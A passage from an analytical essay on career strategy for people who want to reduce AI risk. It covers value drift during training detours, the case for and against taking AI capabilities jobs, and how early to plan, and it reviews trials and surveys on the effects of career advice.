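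All these samples predate the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022, which disgraced one of the movement's largest donors. Some people who then stopped calling themselves effective altruists presumably kept their jobs in AI safety, but a survey of the movement would count them as losses. An AI safety researcher who moved to a bank and gave away a tenth of her pay would count as having stayed by the standard used for the retreat. Someone planning a detour would need to know what share of people who left AI safety to train later came back to work on it, and none of these sources measured that.

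Members' own predictions don't help much either. The 2024 EA Survey had roughly 1,850 respondents (Ballan, *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*), and about 86% of those who answered thought they would probably still be involved in three years. But the survey didn't include people who had already left. The member who reviewed 38 contacts also reported that most of those who drifted had once been very confident that they wouldn't.

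### Adding drift to the calculation

In the earlier example, a year of preparation makes the student 30% more productive, and her horizon is five years. She produces 5.2 units if she prepares and 5 if she starts at once. If preparing also adds a probability *q* that she never returns, her expected output is 5.2 × (1 − *q*), which falls to 5 when

*q* = 1 − 5/5.2, or about 4%.

One extra departure among every 26 people who take this route therefore cancels the whole advantage.

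Only drift beyond what she would have faced on the direct path counts against the detour, because people also burn out or lose interest in AI safety jobs. If she had a 90% chance of staying committed on the direct path and an 88% chance after a detour, the detour would reduce that chance by about 2% in relative terms (1 − 88/90) and would still be worthwhile.

The table gives the extra chance of not returning that would cancel a year of preparation at other horizons.

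| Time horizon | Preparation raises output by 30% | By 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 4% | 17% |
| 10 years | 15% | 26% |
| 20 years | 19% | 30% |
| 40 years | 21% | 32% |

A short horizon makes the plan to prepare first fragile because preparing brings only a small gain. Someone with forty years ahead of her can accept a one in five chance of never returning to existential risk work if the training is good enough.

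Todd's estimates give a rough idea of whether 4% is a lot. Spread evenly over five years, a 20% drop-out rate is about 4.4% a year and a 30% rate is about 6.9%. Suppose the student faces the lower rate in any year she works in AI safety and the higher rate during a year outside it, where fewer of her friends share her aims. Over five years, preparing yields 4.53 units and starting now yields 4.58, so preparing no longer has an advantage. Over twenty years, preparing yields 15.9 units and starting now yields 13.5.

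This probably exaggerates the effect of a year away. People who were already losing interest are more likely to let their friendships in the community lapse, so some of the gap between Todd's groups must come from that earlier loss of interest.

People who stay away can still do some good. A commenter on the critique by Adekoya and colleagues thought that someone earning six figures in technology might be happy to stay and donate rather than change careers again. If those donations did a fifth as much good as direct work, the 4% would rise only to about 4.5%.

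### Learning by making AI more capable

Work on AI *capabilities* makes AI systems better at particular skills. It is often the best-paid way to learn machine learning, but it may also lead to dangerous systems being built sooner.

In 2018 the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch advised very junior people that they could build their skills through general AI research, as long as they kept career growth and safety separate in their minds. He worried less about beginners speeding up AI than about them starting to tell themselves their work was relevant to safety when it wasn't. One reader objected that general AI research and safety research can't be separated so neatly. Teaching a model from fewer examples is ordinary capabilities research, but an AI may need that ability to learn what people value. Another reader doubted Critch's suggestion that beginners should spend more time absorbing research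 than producing it, having seen people who were excellent at studying get completely lost when they had to find a new problem themselves.

Some time before June 2023, 80,000 Hours put the question to 22 people it considered well informed, and 11 replied. One thought the skills a junior employee gained at a leading company would probably outweigh the harm she did, even on fairly pessimistic views of capabilities work. Another thought the first effect of such work was "to hasten the destruction of everything". Others would accept it only if it was done in private, or if the person had friends outside who still worried about the risk. One expert, who answered in more detail, distinguished work on the bottlenecks to AGI, such as making it cheaper to train large models, from work that barely affects them. This expert advised against working on the bottlenecks, even to learn or to advance a career,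 unless the work clearly helps alignment or comes with careful precautions, but told students not to worry, because very few student projects matter much either way.

One of the experts who favoured such jobs pointed out that about 6,000 authors had attended NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, in 2021, so one more person would add only 1/6,000. Taken literally, this means that a year of her work would bring transformative AI forward by about an hour and a half, and everyone working on safety would lose that time. If there are 1,400 of them, as a commenter on the shortage of grantmakers estimated, together they would lose 1,400/6,000, or about 0.23 years of work. If a year of their work is worth about as much as a year of hers, that is slightly more than the 0.2 units she gains by preparing in the five-year example.

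The result is only illustrative. Another forum commenter assumed ten capabilities workers for every safety worker, which implies a loss of 0.1 years, so the preparation would still be worthwhile. Most conference authors contribute little to the most advanced models, while a strong engineer on the team that trains them could contribute far more than average. The student might also displace someone nearly as good, but 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) gives this argument little weight. A company that offers her the job probably expects her to do it better than the next candidate, which is bad if the work is harmful.

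Rogero rejects such jobs altogether, including those on safety teams. In *So You Want to Work at a Frontier AI Lab* (June 2025), he argues that most safety research at these companies makes their products more useful or gives them an excuse to keep scaling. He also disputes that they are good places to train, because he thinks they offer little mentoring and hire only researchers who could already do good research elsewhere. 80,000 Hours, by contrast, ranks the career capital from these jobs among the best available for AI safety, but warns that a government or an independent evaluator may hesitate to hire someone who still owns shares in the company.

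Rogero's point about hiring is a good reason for the student to apply to safety organisations before she accepts a capabilities job. It applies less strongly to people those organisations have already rejected. One forum commenter recommended that these people work on applications of AI at a relatively harmless company, because AI safety has too few mentors to train everyone. Such a job is very different from designing the next frontier model, so the commenter and Rogero might agree about more job offers than their conclusions suggest.

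### Whether the advice has changed

80,000 Hours rewrote its review of these jobs in 2024 because events at OpenAI had made it more concerned about them. The board had dismissed and then reinstated the chief executive, several senior safety staff had left complaining of a lack of support, and it emerged that the company had used financial pressure to stop former employees criticising it. 80,000 Hours still concluded that "it's complicated", and its verdict was the same in September 2026. It favours jobs in safety, security and some areas of governance, and advises people to avoid most others, including sales and operations, unless they feel very confident in the company's leadership.

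Some of its details are out of date. It described work done after a model's initial training as less likely to speed up transformative AI, but companies have since made large gains in reasoning by applying reinforcement learning at that stage. A student who joins a "post-training" team today can't assume that she is far from the frontier.

A newer page, 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?*, stresses using influence more than acquiring it. It tells people at frontier companies that they have expertise and influence "that may disappear soon", and gives examples of employees who challenged OpenAI or left for government and nonprofit work. This advice is for people with some standing, since a new recruit would have little influence to use.

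The prospect of short AI timelines has also weakened the case for capabilities work as training, regardless of how any company behaves. In 2018 a beginner could reasonably expect to have many years to make up for the harm. If the November forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is right, someone who starts a two-year capabilities job now will finish after AI has taken over much of the research she was training for. She would have contributed to AI progress when safety researchers had the least time left. On longer timelines, she would still have years to use what she learned, but so would someone who trained at a safety organisation or an ordinary software firm.

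### Safeguards

No common safeguard against drift has strong evidence behind it. The most plausible is keeping friends who work on the problem. In *Value drift in the effective altruism movement*, Jurczyk (2019) interviewed 18 members of the movement. Most reported no significant drift, and those who reported it often mentioned losing touch with the community, competing values or burnout. Jurczyk acknowledges that the volunteers were more involved than most members, so people who had drifted furthest were probably missing.

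Friends can also make it harder to change one's mind for good reasons, especially if they all belong to the same movement. 80,000 Hours recommends keeping friends outside the company, so that the student doesn't talk only to people whose income depends on its success. The same applies in the AI safety field, where many people's incomes depend on the risk being serious. She would benefit from knowing a few thoughtful people whose income depends on neither.

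80,000 Hours also suggests that anyone on a detour should attend conferences, volunteer or donate 1% of their income. A donation that small is easy to keep up, but it is a poor sign of whether she would accept a large pay cut. The member who reviewed 38 contacts preferred stronger commitments, such as paying into a fund that can only go to charity, or choosing qualifications with little use elsewhere. The fund protects her donations but doesn't make her more likely to return from the detour. Narrow qualifications might, but they would also make it hard to switch if she found a good reason to work on something else.

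A side project helps more, because it produces something useful and gives future employers recent work to look at. If the student spent the equivalent of one day a week on direct work during her preparatory year, she would add 0.2 units, and the extra drift she could tolerate in the five-year example would rise from about 4% to nearly 8%. But if the project took a fifth of her training time and cut her gain from 30% to 24%, she could tolerate only about 3%.

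A fixed review date can also help with procrastination. Adekoya and colleagues point out that the best time to return is hard to judge and that returning always involves some risk, so people may keep putting it off. The student might keep waiting for her next promotion, for example. Before she starts, she could agree with a friend in the field that she will apply for three AI safety jobs after ten months, and write down what would justify staying longer. Learning to manage a team might qualify, but a pay rise wouldn't. She would then have real offers or rejections to consider, and a record of what she used to think.

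The date won't help much if she can't afford to leave then. 80,000 Hours advises people at AI companies to avoid commitments that would make quitting very hard, and pay that rises the longer someone stays makes this more difficult. If she keeps her spending close to what an AI safety job would pay, she can save the rest to live on after she quits and get some practice living on the lower salary.

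## The case for planning early

A student with one year left has already made many of the choices that determine what she can do next. She has picked her degree and most of her courses, and most of her summers are over. A first-year student has nearly all of these choices ahead of him, but graduation seems far away and few of his friends are thinking about careers yet.

*Planning* means choosing what to learn and do next based on long-term aims. It doesn't require committing to one path, which would mean giving up other options, for example by taking a degree that leads to only one kind of job. Suppose the first-year student thinks he might like AI policy and spends a summer in a politician's office to find out. If he hates it and drops policy in September, the plan has worked, because he has learned that policy doesn't suit him. People can also commit without planning. One person spent ten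 years in academia, through a master's and a PhD, without intending to stay there, because each stage seemed a natural and pleasant next step. They later wished they had felt more urgency.

### What a first-year student can still change

In an essay for other students, an organiser of an effective altruism group argued for starting early. Employers want experience even for junior jobs, but people get experience mainly by having jobs. The organiser argued that this problem is easiest to overcome when young, because employers expect less and fewer competitors have any experience. Someone who shadows an electrical engineer for a week at 16 may be one of the few applicants with any experience when a robotics firm recruits interns two years later. That internship then helps them get their first full-time job. The organiser thought this applied mostly to government and industry, where applicants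 compete with people who have been gaining experience for years.

The essay's next premise is that university makes it unusually easy to try things. A student can sit in on another department's lectures, work in a professor's lab over the summer or help run a conference. Graduates can take an economics course online, but many struggle to motivate themselves. The final year is a bad time to start, at least in Britain, because the most important exams fall then and many employers have already made offers to the previous summer's interns. After graduation, people face pressure from family and friends, and the need to pay rent, to take whatever job they can get, and a full-time job leaves little time to think about a better one.

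Poor grades early in college can rule out some careers because they limit the average a student can graduate with. 80,000 Hours' *College advice* says that academia and some professional courses, such as law and medicine, require top grades, which in America means an average above 3.6 out of 4. A student who has averaged 3.2 for three years can reach only 3.4 with a perfect final year. A student who has averaged 3.2 for one year can still reach 3.6 by averaging about 3.73 over the other three, which is hard but possible.

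### How much early experience is worth

Experiments support the premise about experience, but the effects are modest. Baert, Neyt and colleagues sent 1,248 fictitious CVs to real job openings and found that an internship made an interview 12.6% more likely (*Student Internships and Employment Opportunities after Graduation*). Nunley, Pugh and colleagues (2016) found a 14% increase in a similar American test of business jobs. If an applicant without an internship gets an interview one time in five, an internship would add one interview for every 36 to 40 applications.

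Nunley and colleagues thought the most likely explanation was signalling, meaning that an internship shows employers an ability the applicant already had. In that case, a student who starts early may just take an interview from someone equally able, and the advantage would shrink if everyone started early. The advantage can still matter to someone who wants to reduce existential risk, but only if they would do more in the job to reduce that risk than the person they displace.

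An internship can also lead directly to a job. The essay claims that many employers make offers to more than 90% of their interns, but the averages are lower. NACE's *Intern Conversion Rate Hits Highest Mark in Five Years* (2026) reports a survey of 284 organisations, mostly members of an American association of colleges and employers. In 2024–25, 63.1% of their interns became employees and 88.3% of offers were accepted, which implies that about 71% of interns received offers. In an older British survey of 107 employers, reported in Bdaily's *Internships increase and over half lead to top graduate job offers* (2018), 57% did. Even 57% is a good chance of a job, though these interns had already been chosen over other applicants. An early offer also matters more when graduate jobs are scarce. Tyler's *5 trends you need to know from ISE’s Recruitment Survey 2025* (2025) reports that British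 employers hired 8% fewer graduates in 2025 than the year before.

One reader of the essay wanted people to start even earlier, and urged 15- to 17-year-olds to work very hard to get into a prestigious university. The evidence that this helps is mixed. 80,000 Hours cites a 2002 study by Stacy Dale and Alan Krueger, who compared American students of seemingly similar ability and found that those at more selective colleges later earned about as much as the others, although students from low-income families earned more if they went to a more selective college. 80,000 Hours still leans towards elite universities because of the people students meet there, but says it isn't sure.

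### Is planning worth 800 hours?

A 40-year career, at 40 hours a week and 50 weeks a year, contains 80,000 hours. According to the *Introduction* to 80,000 Hours' career guide, anyone who could use those hours just 1% better should be willing to spend up to 800 of them, or 20 weeks of full-time work, finding out how. An earlier version of the guide compared choosing a career to choosing a restaurant. It said that people who would spend six minutes discussing where to go for a two-hour dinner, or 5% of the dinner's length, should be willing to spend up to 5% of their careers, or 4,000 hours, deciding what to do with them. The comparison is based on how people choose restaurants, so it doesn't show that two years of full-time thought would make a career 5% better.

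The 800 hours are an upper limit on the planning time that a 1% improvement could justify. Someone who spent that long planning and then used the remaining 79,200 hours 1% better would get the equivalent of 79,992 ordinary hours, slightly less than the 80,000 they would have had without planning.

The best amount of planning is probably well below the ceiling, because the first few hours do the most good. Suppose, for illustration, that planning could never add more than 800 hours' worth of output, and that the first 40 hours of it achieve half of this. The gain after *h* hours might then be

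800 × *h*/(*h* + 40).

The student should stop planning when another hour of it adds less than an hour's worth of output, which happens at √(800 × 40) − 40, or about 139 hours. By then she has gained the equivalent of 621 hours, or 482 after subtracting the time she spent planning. If she continued to 800 hours, she would gain 762, a net loss of 38.

A shorter horizon lowers both figures. 80,000 Hours mentions a joke that it should rename itself "20,000 hours" because the next ten years could matter so much. One per cent of 20,000 hours is 200, and the best stopping point in the example falls to about 49 hours. The stopping point would fall by the same amount if her career were of normal length but planning had only a 1 in 4 chance of helping at all.

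The gain could also be much larger than 1%. If planning had a 1 in 20 chance of leading her to work that did twice as much good, the expected gain would be 5%, and the ceiling on worthwhile planning time would be 4,000 hours. But if the first 40 hours still produced half of the possible gain, the best stopping point would rise only to 360 hours. The case for some planning is therefore much stronger than the case for hundreds of hours of it.

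The calculation also treats all hours as equal, but planning happens early, when it competes with study. If a year of study takes 1,200 hours and raises a student's output by 3% for life, replacing two thirds of it with 800 hours of planning would lower her output by 2%, twice the expected gain from planning. Replacing 139 hours would lower it by about 0.35%, against a gain of nearly 0.8%. She could reduce the loss further by using some of those hours to apply for jobs. Advisers often meet people who agonise over several options when a few applications would have shown them which ones were available.

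### Testing a path while studying

Planning early is most valuable when it makes exploration cheaper. In the earlier example, where an untried path had a 1 in 5 chance of yielding 2 units a year instead of the known path's 1, a graduate who tested it for a year could expect 1.2*T* − 0.8 units over *T* years, because a failed test cost a year of work. If the first-year student can run the same test over a summer or alongside his courses, he has no work to lose. Counting *T* from graduation, he expects

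0.2 × 2*T* + 0.8 × *T* = 1.2*T*.

| Years of useful work after graduation | No test | Test after graduating | Test while studying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| 5 | 5 | 5.2 | 6 |
| 40 | 40 | 47.2 | 48 |

The graduate still needs a horizon of more than four years to justify the test, but the student should run it as long as his horizon extends past graduation. In this example, planning early means noticing in the first or second year that the path is worth testing, while the test still requires giving up very little.

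People usually learn less about a job in a summer than in a year, though. If the summer ruled out only half of the bad paths, as the weekend project did in the earlier example, he would still need a year-long test after graduating, and the plan would be worthwhile only at horizons of more than two years.

The test may also disrupt his studies. If it made him graduate six months late, he would need a horizon of more than three years to break even. If it made him learn less and this lowered his output in every later year, the test would stop being worthwhile once the loss reached one sixth. A longer career wouldn't help in that case, because the loss would last as long as the benefit.

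Someone who starts a four-year degree in 2026 will graduate in 2030. If AI ends his horizon before then, *T* is zero and even the best-chosen career will have no effect. A first-year student who takes the shortest forecasts seriously therefore also has to plan what he could contribute before he graduates, and what kind of offer would be worth leaving his degree for.

### What the student gives up

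Students who spend time on internships, applications and side projects have less for coursework, sleep and friends. 80,000 Hours thinks coursework is often the right thing to cut. It says most people never use 90% or more of what they learn at college, and many employers accept middling grades. It suggests that American students drop several optional courses to make room for projects, internships or running a society. It calls this advice tentative and says it hasn't researched the subject in depth.

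In *College life with short AGI timelines*, a recent Harvard graduate describes going further. The graduate's median forecast for AGI fell from 20 years away in the first year of college to three in the final year, and has since risen to five. The graduate avoided nearly all time-consuming courses and designed a major with few requirements, which freed hundreds of hours for AI safety research, part-time work and organising other students. The graduate reasoned that if a career will last less than a decade, each hard course uses up whole percentage points of it. That is about right for a 200-hour course, which takes up 1% of a ten-year career and 2% of a five-year one, compared with 0.25% of a forty-year one.

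The graduate now regrets not taking more advanced statistics, because the work turned out to need it. A commenter objected more generally that if most of a person's impact comes from a few exceptional results, it may be right to spend half their time on obscure theory whose use isn't yet clear. This is a serious problem for anyone who cuts courses to suit a plan, since first-year students know little about what they will need to know. That is a good reason to drop courses that are merely time-consuming before courses in mathematics or statistics, which are hard to learn alone.

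Grades are easy to undervalue too. One graduate who had picked up the idea that grades don't matter later called it wrong advice, because master's programmes ask for them and employers treat them as a sign of hard work. Students who want to keep a research career open should protect their grades first and fit tests of possible careers around them.

People also commonly sacrifice friendships and health. 80,000 Hours says that university may be people's best chance to make lifelong friends, and that it knows many who regret not spending more time meeting people. Friends can also help each other's careers. The Harvard graduate says one of the most useful things they have done was to send a friend a ten-second message telling them to apply to MATS.

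### Why make a plan that will change?

Many of the people 80,000 Hours has advised would never have predicted the jobs they ended up in. Its *How to make your career plan* calls it a "planning puzzle" that people benefit from making plans even though most plans change radically long before anyone completes them.

One explanation is that some steps in a plan remain useful after the plan fails. Suppose the first-year student has a 30% chance of sticking with AI policy. Learning how one ministry works would be worth 10 units if he does and nothing if he doesn't, so its expected value is 3. A statistics course would be worth 6 on any path. He should take the statistics course, even though it would help him less if he stayed in AI policy. A plan can also draw attention to things that people rarely acquire by accident, such as contacts in biosecurity.

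The guide divides a career into three stages: exploration, development (building career capital) and deployment (using it). According to the guide, readers should decide which stage they are in, but a reasonable guess is enough, and they shouldn't keep exploring until they are confident. The guide has lowered the age at which deployment usually starts from 36 to 34, a much smaller shift than the one in forecasts of transformative AI. But it now also says that a younger person with a very short horizon can go straight to deployment.

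It recommends forming a broad long-term vision of one to five problems and one to three kinds of role, and spending most of the effort on finding the next step, which typically lasts one to three years. Jobs on the same path vary so much that a nuclear policy job with an excellent mentor could be better than an average pandemic policy job, even for someone who thinks pandemics matter more.

80,000 Hours borrows a scheme for backup plans from Reid Hoffman, the founder of LinkedIn. Plan A is the best route to the vision, Plan B is a nearby alternative, and Plan Z is a way to pay the bills if both fail. Megan Cansfield, who was studying in Beijing, wanted to advise on international agreements about AI. Her Plan A was to work her way up in the US government, her Plan B was consulting focused on Asia or other public-sector work, and her Plan Z was to return to corporate investigations, where she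 had experience. She then applied for an advertised job analysing Chinese social media at the US embassy, and got it. By 2025 she had a fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI. She was lucky that the embassy was hiring, but someone without her aims might have ignored the advertisement.

A backup can also make a risky plan much safer. Bill Gates is famous for dropping out of Harvard, but his company was already making sales and he had arranged a year's leave, so he could have gone back.

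80,000 Hours advises people to review their plans every 6 to 24 months, or when they expect important news, and to ask what they have learned since the last review. For someone with a five-year horizon, 24 months is 40% of that time, so reviewing every 6 months is safer. Reviewing every week would be worse, because no career path would get a fair test.

### Planned happenstance

John Krumboltz, a professor of education and psychology at Stanford, rejected much of this. He held that what people should be when they grow up "need not and should not be planned in advance", as quoted in the University of St Andrews' *Planned Happenstance; or, not having a plan*. He developed his theory of *planned happenstance* from 1995 to the early 2000s, according to Tahatū Career Navigator's *Krumboltz's theory of planned happenstance* (2025). Its premise is that chance plays a large part in careers. People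 can't predict chance events, but they can learn to create and use them by trying varied activities, staying alert to alternatives and taking risks even when they might be rejected. According to Careers.govt.nz's summary of the theory, indecision is desirable because it leaves people free to benefit from unexpected events.

David Epstein, who wrote *Range*, reports a similar pattern among people who succeeded by unusual routes. The researcher Ogi Ogas told him that they all planned for the short term, looking for the best match at the moment and expecting to switch within a year if something better appeared. But this evidence has the same selection problem as the studies of top performers.

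Krumboltz and 80,000 Hours would both tell a first-year student to try something interesting next summer and to apply even if he may be turned down. They disagree about whether he should have a career goal in mind. Krumboltz's approach suits someone who would be content in many good careers. It is less suited to someone who wants to prevent engineered pandemics, because few chance opportunities will be related to pandemics.

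A short horizon also leaves less time for luck. Suppose that a chance event that would greatly improve the student's career comes along about once every five years. He has a 98% chance of at least one such event in twenty years, but only a 45% chance in three. If he doubled the rate by going to talks and asking people about openings, his chance over three years would rise to 70%. A short horizon therefore gives him more reason to seek out chance events instead of relying on them to happen.

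### Fixation and anxiety

A student who plans at 18 may become attached to a path he chose before he knew much about it or himself. Malamud found that English students, who choose a subject while still at school, were more likely than Scottish students to end up in work unrelated to their subject. 80,000 Hours warns that specialised skills can lose their value if the situation changes, though it usually thinks specialising is worth the risk for people who keep a backup. Reviewing the plan helps only if the student is prepared to change course, and that becomes harder once he has told his AI safety club that he is going to be a researcher. He could instead tell them what he is testing and when he will decide.

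One reader of the essay on starting early thought that reading it at college might have done them more harm than good, by adding to the moral pressure to get everything right quickly. They had tended to underperform in jobs that looked good on paper. When the work absorbed them, they had tended to do better and find better jobs afterwards. The writer replied that what excites people at first often has little impact. Another commenter had seen more students plan too little than too much, but suspected that effective altruists were more prone to over-optimising. If so, appeals to plan early mostly reach people who need them less than their classmates do. A student who already worries about his career every day would probably gain more from submitting two applications than from spending another evening comparing career paths.

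### Unequal access to free time

The calculation for trying out jobs while studying assumes that the student's summers are free. A contributor to 80,000 Hours' *Career advice I wish I'd been given when I was young* (2019) conceded that some of their own advice was much easier for people from well-off backgrounds with no one to support. A student who has to work in a shop all summer can't also work unpaid in a politician's office. Employers might even hold the shop job against the student if they take it as a sign of little interest in the subject.

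If he can't test the untried path until after he graduates, the lower figures in the table apply to him. Over forty years, he expects 47.2 units and a richer classmate expects 48, a difference of less than 2%. Over five years, the difference is 13%. Over three years, the test is no longer worth running, and he expects 17% less than his classmate. Unequal access to free time therefore matters much more if transformative AI is close.

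Paid placements remove much of this disadvantage, and planning early can help a student find them before their deadlines pass. The 7,532 interns in the 2018 British survey were all paid. A student with no savings should generally choose a paid internship at an ordinary technology firm over an unpaid one at an AI safety group, unless a grant would cover his rent.

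## What trials and surveys show about advice and planning

The case for planning early relied on assumed figures, such as the 1% by which planning might improve a career. Experiments on career advice could replace some of them with measurements. The experiments closest to the student's situation come from Animal Advocacy Careers, a nonprofit that helps people find work improving the lives of animals. It gives much the same kind of advice as 80,000 Hours, and many employers in its field are also small nonprofits.

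### Two trials in animal advocacy

Animal Advocacy Careers ran trials of two services, a careers advice call of about an hour and an online course of about nine weeks. The course covered animal advocacy, effective altruism and career strategy, and ended with help drawing up a career plan. The organisation registered both trials in advance, which makes it harder to change the hypotheses after seeing the results. It invited a randomly chosen half of each service's applicants to take part and sent the others an email apologising that it couldn't help them.

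| | One-to-one call | Online course |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 134 | 321 |
| Invited | 68 | 161 |
| Took part | 62 had a call | 120 completed at least a tenth of it, 42 all of it |
| Staff time to set up and run | 15 weeks | 10 weeks |

Six months after people applied, the organisation asked them about their attitudes, career plans, the career steps they had taken, and how much good they now expected to do. It compared the respondents it had invited with those it had turned away. The invited group included people who dropped out of the course, so the determination of those who finished didn't inflate the course's apparent effect.

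People invited to a call scored 1.05 points higher on career-related behaviour. About one extra person in ten reported each of several steps, such as securing a new role they thought would help animals or having several in-depth conversations about their plans. People invited to the course scored 0.67 points higher on changes to their career plans. Most of that difference is equivalent to one extra person in ten substantially changing their long-term plans and about one in fourteen substantially changing which job they meant to apply for next. Neither service seemed to affect attitudes.

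A changed plan can be important without yet having any effect. Animal Advocacy Careers (2022) quotes a student who had always wanted to work or volunteer at an animal sanctuary but, after the course, wanted to focus entirely on changing institutions. The survey would record this as a change even if the student never found a job doing that.

One extra new role for every ten people would be a large effect for an hour's conversation, but the trial was too small to establish it. If 20% of applicants would find such a role without a call and 30% with one, the margin of error on the difference would have been about 15 percentage points in either direction, even if all 134 had answered. A trial would need nearly 600 people to have a good chance of detecting a ten-point difference. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, reanalysed the data with other methods and found effects of similar size,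 but none was statistically significant.

Missing answers are an even bigger problem. Many people never completed the second survey, and more of them were in the control groups. David Reinstein, who had given feedback on the trials, thought this left too much doubt to be confident that either service had worked. The following example, with invented numbers, shows how dropout could produce the whole result. Calls have no effect, and 30 of the 100 people in each group find a new role:

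| | Invited to a call | Turned away |
|---|---|---|
| Found a role and answered | 27 of 30 | 13 of 30 |
| Found no role and answered | 48 of 70 | 37 of 70 |
| Share of answers reporting a new role | 36% | 26% |

The survey could instead understate the benefit of a call if only the most determined of the rejected applicants answered. Statisticians can calculate the best and worst cases for the people who didn't answer, but Reinstein warned that the range is usually very wide when so many are missing.

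Animal Advocacy Careers also checked applicants' jobs on LinkedIn 7.5 to 13 months after they applied, and considered the results promising. This measure avoids losing people who don't answer a survey, and they can't exaggerate their progress to please an adviser. But someone had to judge how useful each job was, and Reinstein recommended using a rater who didn't know which group the applicant was in. A year is also too short to see results for anyone who decided to retrain.

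### Which service led to more jobs?

The calls took about 3.5 times as much staff time per applicant as the course, so Animal Advocacy Careers guessed that the course was slightly more cost-effective. In a rough model, a larger version of the course came out about twice as cost-effective as a larger version of the calls, but the organisation put little weight on this figure.

Later data, however, favoured the calls over the course. The organisation began interviewing people who had found jobs after using its services. It then reduced its count of placements to reflect what these people would probably have done anyway and how important each job was. Stumpe and adkuk (2024), in *Charity Evaluation*, report that the calls led to about 22 placements, or 14.6 after these adjustments, and the course led to about 32, or 8.4 after adjustment. Each adjusted placement cost $3,056 through the calls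 and $6,335 through the course.

The adjustment removed about three quarters of the course's placements, so a raw count would have ranked the two services wrongly. But the comparison is an unfair test of an hour's advice against nine weeks of study, because the organisation offers calls only to people it considers very promising, while anyone can sign up for the course. The adjustments also depend on people's guesses about what they would otherwise have done, and on scores that two people assign and average.

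Across all of Animal Advocacy Careers' services, the adjustments cut 85 placements to about 40. The organization has since reported filling 105 roles in its first five years. If that is a raw count, the same discount would reduce it to about 49.

Animal Advocacy Careers values an adjusted placement at $37,500, assuming that each person is 10% better than the next candidate and stays for 7.5 years at a salary of $50,000. Using this figure, Stumpe and adkuk estimate that the organisation produces about $2.60 of value for every dollar it spends. If each person were only 5% better, the return would roughly halve. Stumpe and adkuk recommend that the organisation collect better evidence for these assumptions.

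### What carries over to existential risk

If the effects are real, the one most likely to carry over is that advice prompts people who already want to help to act within a few months. Like the people in the trial, applicants to 80,000 Hours are volunteers looking for a career that does good. The effect on jobs is less likely to carry over, at least for technical research, because one good conversation isn't enough for someone to learn machine learning and get into a competitive fellowship within six months. Someone with office experience who is considering operations is in a position more like that of the people in the trial.

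Animal Advocacy Careers thought its calls most helped keen people who were already taking steps but didn't yet know much about effective altruism. A student who has read all of 80,000 Hours' guide may therefore gain less from an adviser than someone who has just come across it, unless the adviser can introduce her to an employer.

The trials' method applies here better than their numbers do. 80,000 Hours received 9,444 applications for advice and held 1,317 calls in 2024, according to its review of 2023 to mid-2025. It could choose 600 applicants near its cut-off, offer calls to a random half, and look up everyone's job two years later. The 300 calls would take almost a quarter of a year's advising, but advisers would have given many of them to similar people anyway. As with entry programmes, such a trial would measure the effect on borderline applicants, not on the strongest ones.

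### Feeling decided and finding a job

Research on ordinary career advice is much more extensive, but most of it measures whether advice makes people more certain and better at choosing. A commenter on the animal advocacy trials pointed out that researchers test ways of getting people to volunteer, donate or change their diet, but hardly anyone treats career choice as a way of helping others.

Help with choosing a career seems to make people more certain about their choice. Stumpe and adkuk cite a meta-analysis by Whiston and colleagues (2017), in which people who received such help scored about a third of a standard deviation higher on measures such as how decided they were and how confident they felt about deciding. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person who received help scored above about 63% of those who did not. Nargiza and colleagues (2023) pooled nine studies with 1,433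 school students and found a slightly larger effect of 0.42 (95% confidence interval 0.19 to 0.65).

*Do Online Career Counseling Interventions Work?* (2026) pooled 14 studies of online counselling, with 1,721 participants, and covered only psychological outcomes. Some of the studies had "pre-experimental" designs, which usually means that researchers measured people before and after counselling without a proper comparison group. People who seek counselling when they feel especially lost would probably feel somewhat less lost a few weeks later even without it.

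Becoming more decided can help, because someone who can't choose may miss every deadline. But a student can be firmly decided on the wrong career, and good advice might lower her decidedness score. If an adviser tells her that a fellowship accepts fewer than 3% of applicants, she may leave less confident and less decided, but with a much better idea of where to apply.

Perdrix (2012), also cited by Stumpe and adkuk, followed people after career counselling and found that most put their choice into practice within a year. Some only partly did so, and others changed their minds, mostly with good results. This is weak evidence that counselling caused them to act, because many people who settle on a career would take steps towards it within a year without a counsellor. The study does suggest that people often change a plan soon after making it, and that this needn't be a sign of failure.

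Mackay and colleagues (2015) found that no single type of help was best at improving people's ability to manage their careers. The more effective types shared features such as writing exercises, a good relationship with the adviser, specialist information and a clear purpose for the action plan. The student can reproduce some of these with little effort by writing her plan down and asking someone in the field to criticise it.

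### Trials with later outcomes

CERIC, a Canadian careers research charity, points out that very few studies have examined the long-term consequences of career education. The best is a randomised trial that began in 30 high schools in New Brunswick, Canada. Renée (2022), in *The Long-Term Effects of Financial Aid and Career Education*, linked the trial's 4,390 students to their college and tax records, so the results did not depend on students answering a survey.

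The trial's organisers offered some students twenty workshops from about age 15 to 18. In the first six, students explored careers and learned how to research courses and the job market. Four evening sessions showed parents how to help, and others covered how to deal with setbacks. Students also met people already at college. Some students from poorer families were eligible for a grant instead of the workshops or as well as them. The grant was $4,000 a year for two years if they continued their education.

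Inviting students from poorer families to workshops raised their enrolment in four-year colleges by 8.3 percentage points. By age 28, these students earned about 10% more than the control group. The grant covered most of tuition and led more students to attend and finish community college, but Renée found no evidence that it raised their earnings. The workshops were optional, so the effect on students who attended most of them was probably larger than the average effect of being invited.

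Among students from richer families, the workshops lowered enrolment in four-year colleges by 3.8 percentage points, mostly among those with weaker grades, but the number who graduated did not fall by a similar amount. Renée suggests that some students who would have dropped out decided not to start. Even before the workshops, poorer students faced different obstacles and expectations from richer students with similar grades. In the control group, the poorer students were 13 percentage points less likely to enrol than the richer ones, but in the workshop group the gap was only one point.

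*The Long-Term Effects of Career Guidance in High School* (Renée, 2025), the published version, follows the students to age 29. According to the American Economic Association's summary, *The effect of informational and financial interventions on student outcomes* (2025), the poorer students in the workshop group earned less than the control group during their college years. They began to earn more between 23 and 29, and by their late twenties the difference was about CA$2,700 a year. The financial benefit therefore took at least five years to appear after the last workshop. Someone with only five useful years after leaving school would have borne the cost of the extra education and received almost none of the return.

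This is strong evidence that early guidance can change what people do a decade later, but weaker evidence about a student already at university, because the workshops helped people decide whether and where to study, and she has made that choice. The higher earnings also show that the students found better-paid work, but not that they did more good.

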